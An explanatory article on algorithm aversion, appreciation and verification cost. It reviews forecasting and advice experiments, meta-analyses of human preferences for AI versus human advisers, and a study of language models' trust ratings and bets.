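# Algorithm aversion and the cost of checking automated outputs

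## What do algorithm aversion and verification cost mean?

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment, whether one's own or another person's, over an algorithm's judgment that is at least as good. Verification cost is the human time and effort needed to establish whether an output is right. Psychologists have studied aversion mostly by comparing how people treat forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a person. Verification has become a separate subject more recently, as AI systems have begun to produce reports, diagnoses and code that somebody has to check.

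Algorithm aversion and verification cost both affect what people do with automated outputs at work. Suppose an analyst at a manufacturer has to forecast next quarter's sales of one product. Her first guess is 100 units, and a forecasting model gives 140. She can accept the model's number, set it aside and build a forecast herself, or check it by looking at which past sales went into it, whether a one-off promotion inflated them, and whether a large customer has since left. She would have the same three options if a machine had given her a draft report instead of a number. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) bases its mathematical model of AI-assisted work on these options: a worker does the task by hand, delegates it, or delegates it and verifies the result.

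Firms do leave such forecasts unused. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms by Sanders and Manrodt, in which many firms did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. (Firms that adopt algorithms may also be better run in other ways, so the survey cannot show that the algorithms made the difference.)

### What counts as aversion

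Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe how people often choose a human forecaster over an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. They used "algorithm" for any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, from a simple weighted sum of test scores to a neural network. They built on a long record of comparisons between people and formulas. One analysis they cite, by Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour and found the algorithms about 10% more accurate on average. If that is so, a person who wants accurate forecasts should usually choose the algorithm.

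Researchers have since used the term for several different things. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) collected two dozen published definitions in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*. Some researchers speak of aversion only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others do so whenever people show a basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be superior. Filiz and his co-authors use the stricter definition, under which a person is averse only if she knows that refusing the algorithm lowers her expected payoff and refuses it anyway. In their experiment, participants know that an algorithm performs a service successfully 70% of the time and a human expert 60% of the time, and a success pays €4. Choosing the expert therefore costs 40 cents on average and has no offsetting financial benefit.

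Some researchers defend the broad usage, including Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl. In *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (2020), they treated aversion as a biased assessment, which can appear in attitudes as well as in choices. In *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making* (2024), they define it simply as a preference for humans over algorithms in decision-making, and complain that the field has no shared understanding of what the construct means or how to measure it.

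The choice of definition changes who counts as averse. If the analyst has never seen the model's track record and goes with her own figure of 100, she is averse on the broad definition but not on the strict one. The same is true of a patient who prefers a doctor's diagnosis to that of a program of unknown accuracy. The definition at the head of this section lies between the two, because it excludes people who prefer a human because the human really is better, but doesn't require the person to know how good the algorithm is. Whether the person had reason to know matters a great deal in judging if the preference is a mistake, but not in judging if they have it.

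In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave that name to the opposite effect, in which people give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm than from a person. They also point out that researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, although it was about what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes.

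### Trust, reliance and the ways reliance goes wrong

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is an act, which trust influences but does not determine. An operator may trust an automated controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do with the outputs.

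People who use automated outputs can err by rejecting one that is right (under-reliance) or accepting one that is wrong (over-reliance).

| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Lee and See give industrial examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

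Calibrated reliance means relying on outputs when they are likely to be right and not otherwise. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) stresses that use alone does not show whether reliance is calibrated. An analyst can avoid under-relying by accepting every forecast, or avoid over-relying by rejecting every one, without telling good forecasts from bad. So a study has to measure both errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) does this for teams of people answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. Both errors were rare in that setting, but the percentages have different bases, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net effect.

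The table also leaves out what the person believed before she saw the output. Suppose the analyst had already arrived at 140 by herself. The model also predicts 140, she submits that number, and sales come in at 90. We can't tell whether she over-relied on the model, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes every case in which the first human decision and the advice agree. Other researchers score such cases. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that ten counted any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person's first answer was also wrong. Another ten counted only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Over-reliance rates from the two groups are not directly comparable.

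Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, have a more basic objection, that the table grades people by outcomes. They imagine two identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the table's standard, accepting the prediction was right in the first case and wrong in the second, although no one could have told the cases apart. They propose grading the strategy instead, so that a person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's recommendation when she should expect it to do better than she would. Someone who is right 60% of the time therefore relies appropriately when she defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even if the system fails in that case.

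This is surely the better standard for judging a person, which is why the definition of calibrated reliance above refers to outputs that are *likely* to be right. But it is harder to apply, because an experimenter who knows the correct answers can count errors directly but has to estimate what each participant could reasonably have expected. Most published rates of over- and under-reliance are therefore based on outcomes, and some of the "errors" they include will be bad luck.

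### Two ways to measure aversion

Much of the evidence on aversion comes from two experimental designs, and they measure different things.

In the choice design, participants decide whose forecasts will determine their pay. Dietvorst and his co-authors asked people to act as business school admissions officers and predict the percentile rank of real past students among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases, in which they saw the model's accuracy, their own, or both; others skipped the practice. Each participant then chose to use either their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In one version, the human alternative was another participant. The model was more accurate than the people, so a person who chose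 the human forecasts could expect to earn less.

In the advice task, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, nobody has to choose one source outright. The participant makes a first estimate, receives a piece of advice, and makes a final estimate. The measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that she has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

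If the analyst starts at 100, sees the model's 140 and settles on 120, she has moved 20 of a possible 40 units, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. Occasionally someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it, which gives a value below 0 or above 1. Logg and her co-authors reset these values to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the case can't be used to measure reliance.

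Experimenters test whether the source of advice matters by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the label. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. Since the advice was identical, any difference in the weight of advice between the groups must come from what people assumed about the source.

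A higher weight of advice does not always mean a more accurate estimate. If actual sales turn out to be 105, the analyst tripled her error by moving from 100 to 120. A rough benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen person is to average it with one's own estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. Logg and her co-authors report that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice, even when the adviser is human. The analyst would then end up at 112 to 114.

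That habit is the main reason the two designs can give different answers. Suppose the analyst moves a third of the way towards any advice, whatever its source. In the advice task she shows no aversion, since the label makes no difference to her. In the choice design, where the alternative to the model is her own judgment, she may well pick herself. An observer would record algorithm aversion, but the cause could be overconfidence, which would also have made her turn down a human colleague. The choice design resembles many real decisions, in which people choose between a machine and their own judgment. But when the human option is the participant, the design cannot separate distrust of algorithms from attachment to one's own opinion.

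### Checking and repairing

Fok and Weld use "verification" to mean determining whether a proposed answer is correct. Their standard example is a program that reports that a maze has a way through. If the program reports nothing else, a person can verify the answer only by solving the maze herself. Otherwise, she must either trust the program blindly or ignore it. If the program also draws the path, she can trace it and know within moments whether it works. The drawing lowers the cost of verifying the answer without changing the answer. If the drawn path runs through a wall, however, she learns only that this path fails, and the maze may still have another.

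Most work is harder to check than a path. The analyst can check the model's inputs and arithmetic, but next quarter's sales haven't happened yet, so she can establish only that the forecast is reasonable. Fluent prose in a written report is little evidence that its claims are true. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, and adds that each new reader who wants to verify an argument has to repeat the work.

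Verification also has no natural end. Huang and his co-authors assume that each further unit of checking has a higher cost than the last. A first look catches the conspicuous errors, but after that a worker has to recompute results, compare outside sources or consult an expert. They rightly separate this cost from repair cost, which is the time needed to correct or redo an output found to be wrong. The analyst incurs verification cost every time she checks, even when the forecast is fine, but incurs repair cost only when she believes she has found an error. If she mistakenly rejects a sound forecast because the reason given for it looked odd, she rebuilds it unnecessarily. Whether the time a tool saves outweighs these costs depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong.

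Algorithm aversion and verification cost are linked because each can produce effects associated with the other. A person who distrusts an output spends time checking it, whereas trust, as Lee and See observe, replaces supervision where watching is impractical. Time-consuming checking is also a reason to avoid the tool. If an analyst needs two hours to verify a model's forecast and two hours to make her own, she can decline the model without being averse to algorithms. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) attribute the early commercial success of chat, images and short pieces of code to people's ability to verify the results in seconds.

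Costly checking can also lead people to accept automated outputs. In the model of Huang and colleagues, an unbiased worker may delegate a task and skip the checking because checking would cost her more than the errors it would catch. A small difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to verify carefully and the other not to verify at all. To an observer, the unbiased worker's acceptance looks like excessive trust, just as the analyst's refusal looks like aversion. The choice experiments avoid this confusion because participants commit before they see the forecasts and so have nothing to check. In an office, it is much harder to tell whether bias or the cost of checking explains the behavior.

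## Do people trust automated outputs less than human ones?

Psychologists were puzzled by people's distrust of formulas long before the term "algorithm aversion" existed. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas for outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas did better overall, and most later comparisons agreed, but people who needed predictions still preferred experts.

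In these comparisons, the person and the formula work from the same facts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways to use a file of test results, interviewers' ratings and life history. A clinician can think it over, perhaps with colleagues, or an equation can combine the entries in a fixed way. The comparisons therefore test how well each method combines information. Somebody still has to gather it, and an interviewer's impressions may be a useful input to a formula that predicts better than the interviewer does.

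Dawes (1979) reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even formulas with crudely chosen weights beat clinical intuition at predicting a number, such as a graduate student's grades, from other numbers. He called these formulas "improper" linear models, to distinguish them from "proper" ones, which are weighted sums whose weights give the best possible prediction. The crudest improper model puts every factor on the same scale and adds them up with equal weights.

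The formulas' advantage is dependable but often modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the source of the average lead of about 10% that later researchers cite. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47% of the 136 studies, and clinicians were in only a few. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formula is therefore the better choice for someone who doesn't know which is more accurate in their case, though they will often lose little accuracy by choosing the expert.

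Logg and colleagues quote Daniel Kahneman's recollection that clinical psychologists met Meehl's ideas with "hostility and disbelief". For decades the evidence of aversion consisted largely of such stories, which became widely accepted before anyone tested them. Later experiments gave conflicting results. People who imagined themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation when it came from a doctor than from a computer. But people working through logic problems agreed with the same argument more when it came from an "expert system" than from a human, even after they had seen the system make mistakes.

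### Seeing a model make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that the missing variable was experience, and that people might be willing to use an algorithm they know nothing about but abandon it after seeing it err. To test this, they varied what participants saw before they chose which forecasts would determine their pay.

There were four conditions. The control group skipped the practice round, the "human" group saw only the results of the human forecasts, the "model" group saw only the results of the model's forecasts, and the "model-and-human" group saw both. In Study 2, everyone was in the model-and-human condition. In Study 4, the human forecaster was an earlier participant, so people in the human condition saw someone else's errors.

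Three of the five studies used the business school task, in which a student's success was an equal mix of grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years after graduation. In the other two, people ranked individual American states from 1 to 50 by how many airline passengers departed from them in 2011. For each state, they saw its number of major airports and its rank on population, income, travel spending and number of counties.

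| Study | Participants | Forecast | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | People's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Student's percentile | Own forecasts | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 206 | Student's percentile | Own forecasts | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | State's rank | Own forecast | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036 | State's rank | Own forecast | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 354 | Student's percentile | Another participant's forecasts | 22.0 | 26.6 |

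The model forecast better than people every time. Its forecasts of student success had a correlation of .53 with actual results, compared with .16 for people's forecasts. For forecasts of airline passengers, the correlations were .92 and .69. In Study 1, participants could expect to earn $1.78 by betting on the model's forecasts and $1.38 by betting on their own.

In all four studies that varied experience, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen both the model and the human make forecasts, although 83% of them, across all five studies, had just seen the model do better. Seeing the human's errors, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce the share of people who bet on the human.

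Confidence followed the same pattern. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model in Study 1 averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. The corresponding averages were 3.75 and 3.34 in Study 3b, and 3.30 and 2.86 in Study 4. Seeing the human's results significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant.

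Some of this loss of confidence corrected an overestimate. The control group in Study 1 guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. The actual figure was about 18%, calculated from the model's average earnings of $1.78 over ten forecasts, with a dollar paid for each forecast that close. People who had watched only the model guessed 28%, which was still too high but much closer. Those who had seen both forecasters expected the model to be that accurate 37% of the time and themselves 32%, yet most made the costly mistake of betting on themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters also chose the human.

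Part of this result could reflect attachment to one's own opinion rather than distrust of algorithms, because in four of the five studies the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgment. Study 4 did not use that alternative, and seeing the model perform still made participants less willing to choose it. But they were more willing overall to bet on the model than participants in Study 1. Study 2 also points to self-confidence. Fewer people chose the model when the experimenters paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easier target. Participants given this target were about as confident in the model as the others, but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67).

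The evidence that people avoid a model even after seeing it outperform them is weaker in Study 3a. Participants who had seen the model beat them were not significantly less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform (p = .111, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine). Dietvorst and colleagues had also found weaker results in earlier, similar studies, and they repeated the experiment as Study 3b with 1,036 people to rule out a fluke. The difference was significant in Study 3b (p = .002), as it was in Studies 1 and 4, so the effect is probably real in the airline task too, but it is not huge. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

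Even in that second group, a majority chose the model. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the control groups, who had seen no results, either preferred the model to the human or were indifferent between them. The experiments are good evidence that people lose trust in an algorithm after watching it fail, but no evidence that they distrust it from the start.

### The same advice under two labels

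Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, changing only whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The advice was only a pound off, so moving further made their estimates more accurate.

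People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's on less numerical tasks. When 215 people forecast where songs would land on the Billboard Hot 100, the average weight of advice was 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people. Another 286 predicted how attractive and funny a fictional person would find a potential date, and the weights were 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for other people.

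Logg and her co-authors showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers who study judgment and offered them a chance at a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give human advice more weight than the algorithm's, by 0.14. Participants instead gave the algorithm's advice more weight, by 0.11. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than those of graduate students.

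Participants may have assumed that the "algorithm" used better data or more careful calculation than the "48 people" did, so the result may reflect a guess about quality more than a liking for machines. A further experiment with 671 people made the quality explicit. It described the human advice as the estimate of one person chosen at random from 314, and the algorithm's advice as based on all 314 estimates. Participants moved their own estimates 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. By the standards of the advice literature, they should have moved about 50% of the way towards the person's, and Logg and her co-authors argue that they should have adopted the algorithm's outright. Participants therefore showed algorithm appreciation, giving the algorithm more weight than the person, but they also underused it more, falling short by about 66 percentage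 points compared with 26 for the person.

People's preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment. In one experiment, 403 people did the airline task from the 2015 studies without a practice round. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate, a large drop but still a majority. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly identical in the two groups, but people rated their own estimates above a stranger's.

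Expertise made a bigger difference. Logg and colleagues gave 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public the photograph and three forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would start the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the public did better with algorithmic advice because the professionals had largely ignored it.

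These professionals resemble Meehl's sceptical clinicians, but they also ignored human advisers, so "resistance to advice" describes their behavior better than "aversion to algorithms". The accuracy comparison also rests on only three forecasts, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. A different set of questions could easily have made ignoring advice look wiser.

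The results from 2015 and 2019 are compatible. Before people see how an algorithm performs, they tend to favor it over another person, and once they have seen its errors they favor it less. Which situation is typical depends on the work. Many forecasts about politics, climate or finance get no feedback for years, while someone who uses a writing assistant every day sees its mistakes regularly.

### What the average hides

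By 2025 there were enough experiments to pool, and two large reviews appeared within months of each other. One seems to find a mild general aversion to automated outputs, and the other finds aversion in some settings and appreciation in others.

Both reviews report their results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. This puts seven-point ratings and weights of advice in the same units. A negative value means people favored the human.

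Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21. If people rated advisers on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the AI's average rating would be about 0.3 points below the human's. If the ratings also followed bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This gap is too small to notice by asking a few colleagues.

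The average is precise, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14, but it poorly predicts the effect in any particular case. The published output of the statistical analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives a prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, so the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anything from a very strong preference for the human to a strong preference for the AI. If the effects are normally distributed around the average, the review's estimate of their spread implies that about a third favor the AI.

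Some of the variation depends on whom the algorithm is compared with. In about four fifths of the results the human was an expert, such as a doctor, and the average was −0.27. When the human was a non-expert, the average was 0.01, which is almost no difference. This largely explains why Logg and colleagues, whose human advisers were mostly ordinary participants, found no aversion. Patients who prefer a doctor to an algorithm of unknown quality may well do so out of respect for doctors.

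The results in which participants had some indication of how the AI and the human compared are closer to a test of aversion in the stricter sense. When the AI was worse than the human, d was −0.53. When the two were equally good, d was −0.23, so people showed some preference for the human even though the human was no more accurate. When the AI was better, d was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the 35 effect sizes behind that estimate are too few to rule out a modest aversion or a modest appreciation. More than 60% of all the effect sizes had no coding for relative performance, so it is hard to say whether a preference for the human was a mistake in those cases.

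In the other review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues analyzed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personalization, that is, for treating someone as an individual with particular circumstances. Where both conditions held, d was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If one rating of an AI and one rating of a human were picked at random, the AI's would be higher about 58% of the time where both conditions held and about 36% of the time otherwise.

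MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, even though AI is at least as good as people at both, because they want someone to take account of who they are. They prefer a human to run experiments with human participants, although this needs little personalization, because they doubt that AI is competent to do it. Views of the same tool can also depend on a person's role. A recruiter may see screening résumés as impersonal work that AI does well, while an applicant feels that her application is personal.

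To test the rule, coders rated each setting on both conditions. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down into four groups. These are the figures from a version of the analysis that leaves out eight outliers:

| | Little need for personalization | Strong need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| **AI more capable** | d = 0.27 (106 effect sizes) | d = −0.43 (27 effect sizes) |
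| **AI less capable** | d = −0.47 (92 effect sizes) | d = −0.36 (181 effect sizes) |

The breakdown shows how both reviews can be right. Only about a quarter of the effect sizes come from settings that favor AI. Averaging the four groups, weighted by their number of effect sizes, gives about −0.23, almost the same as the −0.21 of Zehnle and colleagues. This calculation is rough, and the supplement's alternative way of dividing the settings gives about −0.28. But it suggests that the reviews describe much the same evidence, one as a single average and the other in parts. The average is negative largely because researchers have mostly studied settings where people have a reason to want a human. If they had run more experiments on sales forecasts and fewer on medical care, the average could have been positive even if people's attitudes were the same.

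The capability half of the rule, that people prefer AI where AI seems better and people where people seem better, is not very surprising. Of the 300 effect sizes in the three groups with negative averages, 273 come from settings where the coders thought AI was the less capable option, and it is hard to call choosing the more capable option a bias. The personalization half is more interesting because it predicts that people will turn down an AI they consider more capable. The estimate for it is clearly negative, but it rests on only 27 effect sizes from 14 samples (56 from 23 samples with the alternative division, which also gives a clearly negative estimate), far less evidence than the headline of 163 studies suggests. The rule did better than the obvious alternatives. When Qin and colleagues sorted the settings by how analytical or how emotional they were, no combination significantly predicted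 appreciation.

The reviews contradict each other about robots. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a summary of the review by Qin and co-authors, reports more appreciation for physical machines, such as service robots in restaurants, than for intangible algorithms. In the review by Zehnle and co-authors, robots provoked the strongest resistance (d = −0.83). That figure comes from only 13 effect sizes, so it is weak evidence about robots.

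### Is aversion fading?

Zehnle and colleagues also report that resistance has declined and is now close to zero. The average d was −0.33 for studies published before 2010, −0.47 for those from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 for those from 2015 to 2019, and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. This looks more like a sudden drop around 2020 than a steady decline.

Judgments of AI's competence were closest to neutral, with a recent average of 0.02. Feelings about AI changed more, from −0.60 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.17 since, but they remained slightly negative, as did behavior towards it (−0.19). People now seem to regard AI as about as competent as humans but are still a little less comfortable with it.

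Changing attitudes are one plausible explanation, but researchers' interests changed over the same period. The paper on algorithm appreciation came out in 2019, and if later experimenters chose more settings where AI does well, the average would have moved towards zero even if attitudes had stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment with the same kind of participants over many years.

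The review also claims that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, but the support is patchy. Results that measured actual behavior averaged −0.14, against −0.23 for the rest, and those with real incentives averaged −0.16, against −0.22. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Only 21 of the 440 results came from field settings, and they were slightly more negative than the others.

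The evidence in both reviews is also older than it looks. The newest studies in the Zehnle review date from 2023 and those in the Qin review from 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. The studies are mostly about how people react to "an algorithm" or "an AI" in a written scenario, and the participants had often never used anything like it. Hundreds of millions of people have since had daily experience of AI advice, good and bad.

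### Advice from chatbots

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested how people respond to investment advice from a general-purpose language model. They asked 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. All of the employees had workplace pensions in which they bear the investment risk, so the task resembled a decision they already faced. Each participant then saw a portfolio recommended by "an AI system" and could revise their own. A bonus of up to 30,000 won depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

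Half the participants, chosen at random, saw an aggressive portfolio that GPT-4 Turbo had produced, with 50% of the money in two of the riskier products. The other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, with 10% in those two. Comparing the groups shows how much of the advice people took. Suppose everyone moves a fraction w of the way from her own portfolio to the recommended one:

final portfolio = (1 − w) × own portfolio + w × recommended portfolio

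Random assignment makes the average starting portfolio about the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels it out and leaves w times the difference between the two recommendations. The estimate of w was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.43.

The 37% shift is an average, and about a fifth of participants changed nothing. Of the 81% who revised, nearly all moved toward the advice, and on average they went about half the distance. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference.

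The overall figure is close to the 30 to 35% that people typically move towards a human adviser. But as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, no one in the experiment received human advice, so it does not directly test whether people are averse to a chatbot's advice or treat it like any other adviser's. The 37% also does not show that people relied on the AI too little, because the two recommendations were in opposite directions and there is no single correct amount of risk to take with a pension.

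There is more reason to suspect overconfidence. After the task, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had a higher expected return and lower risk than the AI's. The researchers calculated that this was true for 3%. Participants who held this belief changed their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of the change was toward the AI's portfolio. They answered the question after deciding, so some may have adopted the belief to justify their decision. As in the earlier experiments, people's opinion of their own judgment seems to matter at least as much as their opinion of the machine. The data are from spring 2024, and both GPT models are now well out of date.

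### How language models rate people and algorithms

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might reproduce people's attitudes to algorithms. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) ran versions of the human experiments on eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in mid-2024. They first prompted each model to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks ranging from estimating air traffic to recommending music. Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points, and five of the eight rated the expert higher on every task. In the human survey that the researchers adapted, people favored the human on 77% of tasks.

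The models then had to bet $100 on whether a human expert or an algorithm would get the next case right. Each prompt listed ten past predictions by each forecaster, along with the true outcomes. One forecaster had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half the trials, so an unbiased bettor would have chosen each about equally often. The models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was predicting student performance or whether an offender would reoffend. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and made no clear choice in the rest.

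The language models' ratings favored people, but their bets favored algorithms. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study who had seen the algorithm perform showed almost the reverse, rating the algorithm and the human about equally and then mostly betting on the human. In both cases, a trust questionnaire would have been a poor guide to the choices that followed. The comparison supports no more than that, because the two parts of the language-model study used quite different prompts, and a model's rating is generated text that need not reflect any settled preference.

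When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap in trust ratings had almost vanished. All six now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the other way round. The newer models were also much better at betting on whichever forecaster had the stronger record, and their remaining bias towards algorithms was only borderline significant (p = .06). The cause might be better reasoning or training text that reflects warmer public attitudes to AI, but the study does not establish which. Some researchers now use language models to simulate human participants, and Bo and colleagues warn that newer models may be less suitable for this because they have lost some of the biases that people still have.

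## Why would people trust an automated output less?

Psychologists and economists have proposed at least six reasons why an analyst might set aside a model's sales forecast, and someone who sees only her choice can't tell which one applies. Her employer's best response depends on the reason. He can show her the model's record if she wrongly believes that it never improves, but the record will not help much if she wants to make the decision herself. In that case, she would probably turn down a consultant's forecast too.

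### Machines that do not learn

Someone who thinks machines cannot learn will take a machine's first mistake as a sign of a permanent flaw, but will expect a person who gets something wrong to do better next time. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested this explanation in seven preregistered studies. In the first, 200 people rated how well humans and algorithms can learn while doing a task. For recommending a disease treatment, they rated humans 5.8 out of 7 and algorithms 4.6. The gap was a little smaller for predicting personality traits.

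Another 200 people saw the track record of either a psychologist or an algorithm that evaluated personalities. In both records, 80% of the evaluations were correct, but trust averaged 4.99 for the psychologist and 4.62 for the algorithm. People also rated the psychologist as much more capable of learning from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48).

In their third study, Reich and colleagues tested whether people would trust an algorithm more if they saw that it had improved. Half of the 400 participants saw only the 80% figure. The others saw that the psychologist or algorithm had been right 60% of the time in the first three months, 70% in the first six months and 80% in the first year. Seeing the improvement raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00, about level with the psychologist. Trust in the psychologist barely changed (4.96 and 4.97), presumably because people already assume that psychologists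 improve.

If those figures are cumulative, as the wording suggests, and the workload was steady, the algorithm must have been right 90% of the time in the second half of the year. People who saw the improving record therefore had reason to think the algorithm was now more accurate, as well as able to learn. But they could have drawn the same conclusion about the psychologist, and their trust in the psychologist did not change.

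The fourth study fits the explanation less well. In it, 300 people chose between a psychologist's evaluation and an algorithm's, with a chance of a $1 bonus for picking the accurate one. When they knew nothing about either, 26.7% chose the algorithm. That rose to 50.5% when they saw that the algorithm had been right 80% of the time, and to 66.3% when they saw it improve to that level. The track record alone added 24 percentage points, and evidence of learning added another 16. The researchers had not predicted the first increase, and they suggest that any record may lead people to assume some improvement. A simpler explanation is that 80% was better than participants had expected.

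The machine's name also affected whether people relied on it. When 200 people could either estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to a machine, 43.6% chose the machine when it was called an "algorithm" and 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". The longer name may suggest newer or better technology as well as learning, so this result is weaker evidence for the explanation than the studies with performance records.

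The belief is also sometimes true. The statistical model in the 2015 student-forecasting experiments was a fixed formula, so practice would not have improved it.

### A chance of a perfect answer

People might also reject an algorithm without believing anything false about it. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed that people have "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error". In an example from Chicago Booth, their business school, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. Someone who feels this way will accept worse forecasts on average for a better chance of a perfect one.

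Suppose the model's sales forecasts are always off by 4 units, while a colleague is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The colleague's average error is 5, so the model is more accurate on average. Suppose also, for illustration, that the analyst's disappointment grows with the square root of the error. Her disappointment with the model is always √4 = 2. Her disappointment with the colleague is 0 half the time and √10, or about 3.2, the other half, for an average of 1.6. She therefore prefers the colleague, even if she knows that the model has the smaller average error.

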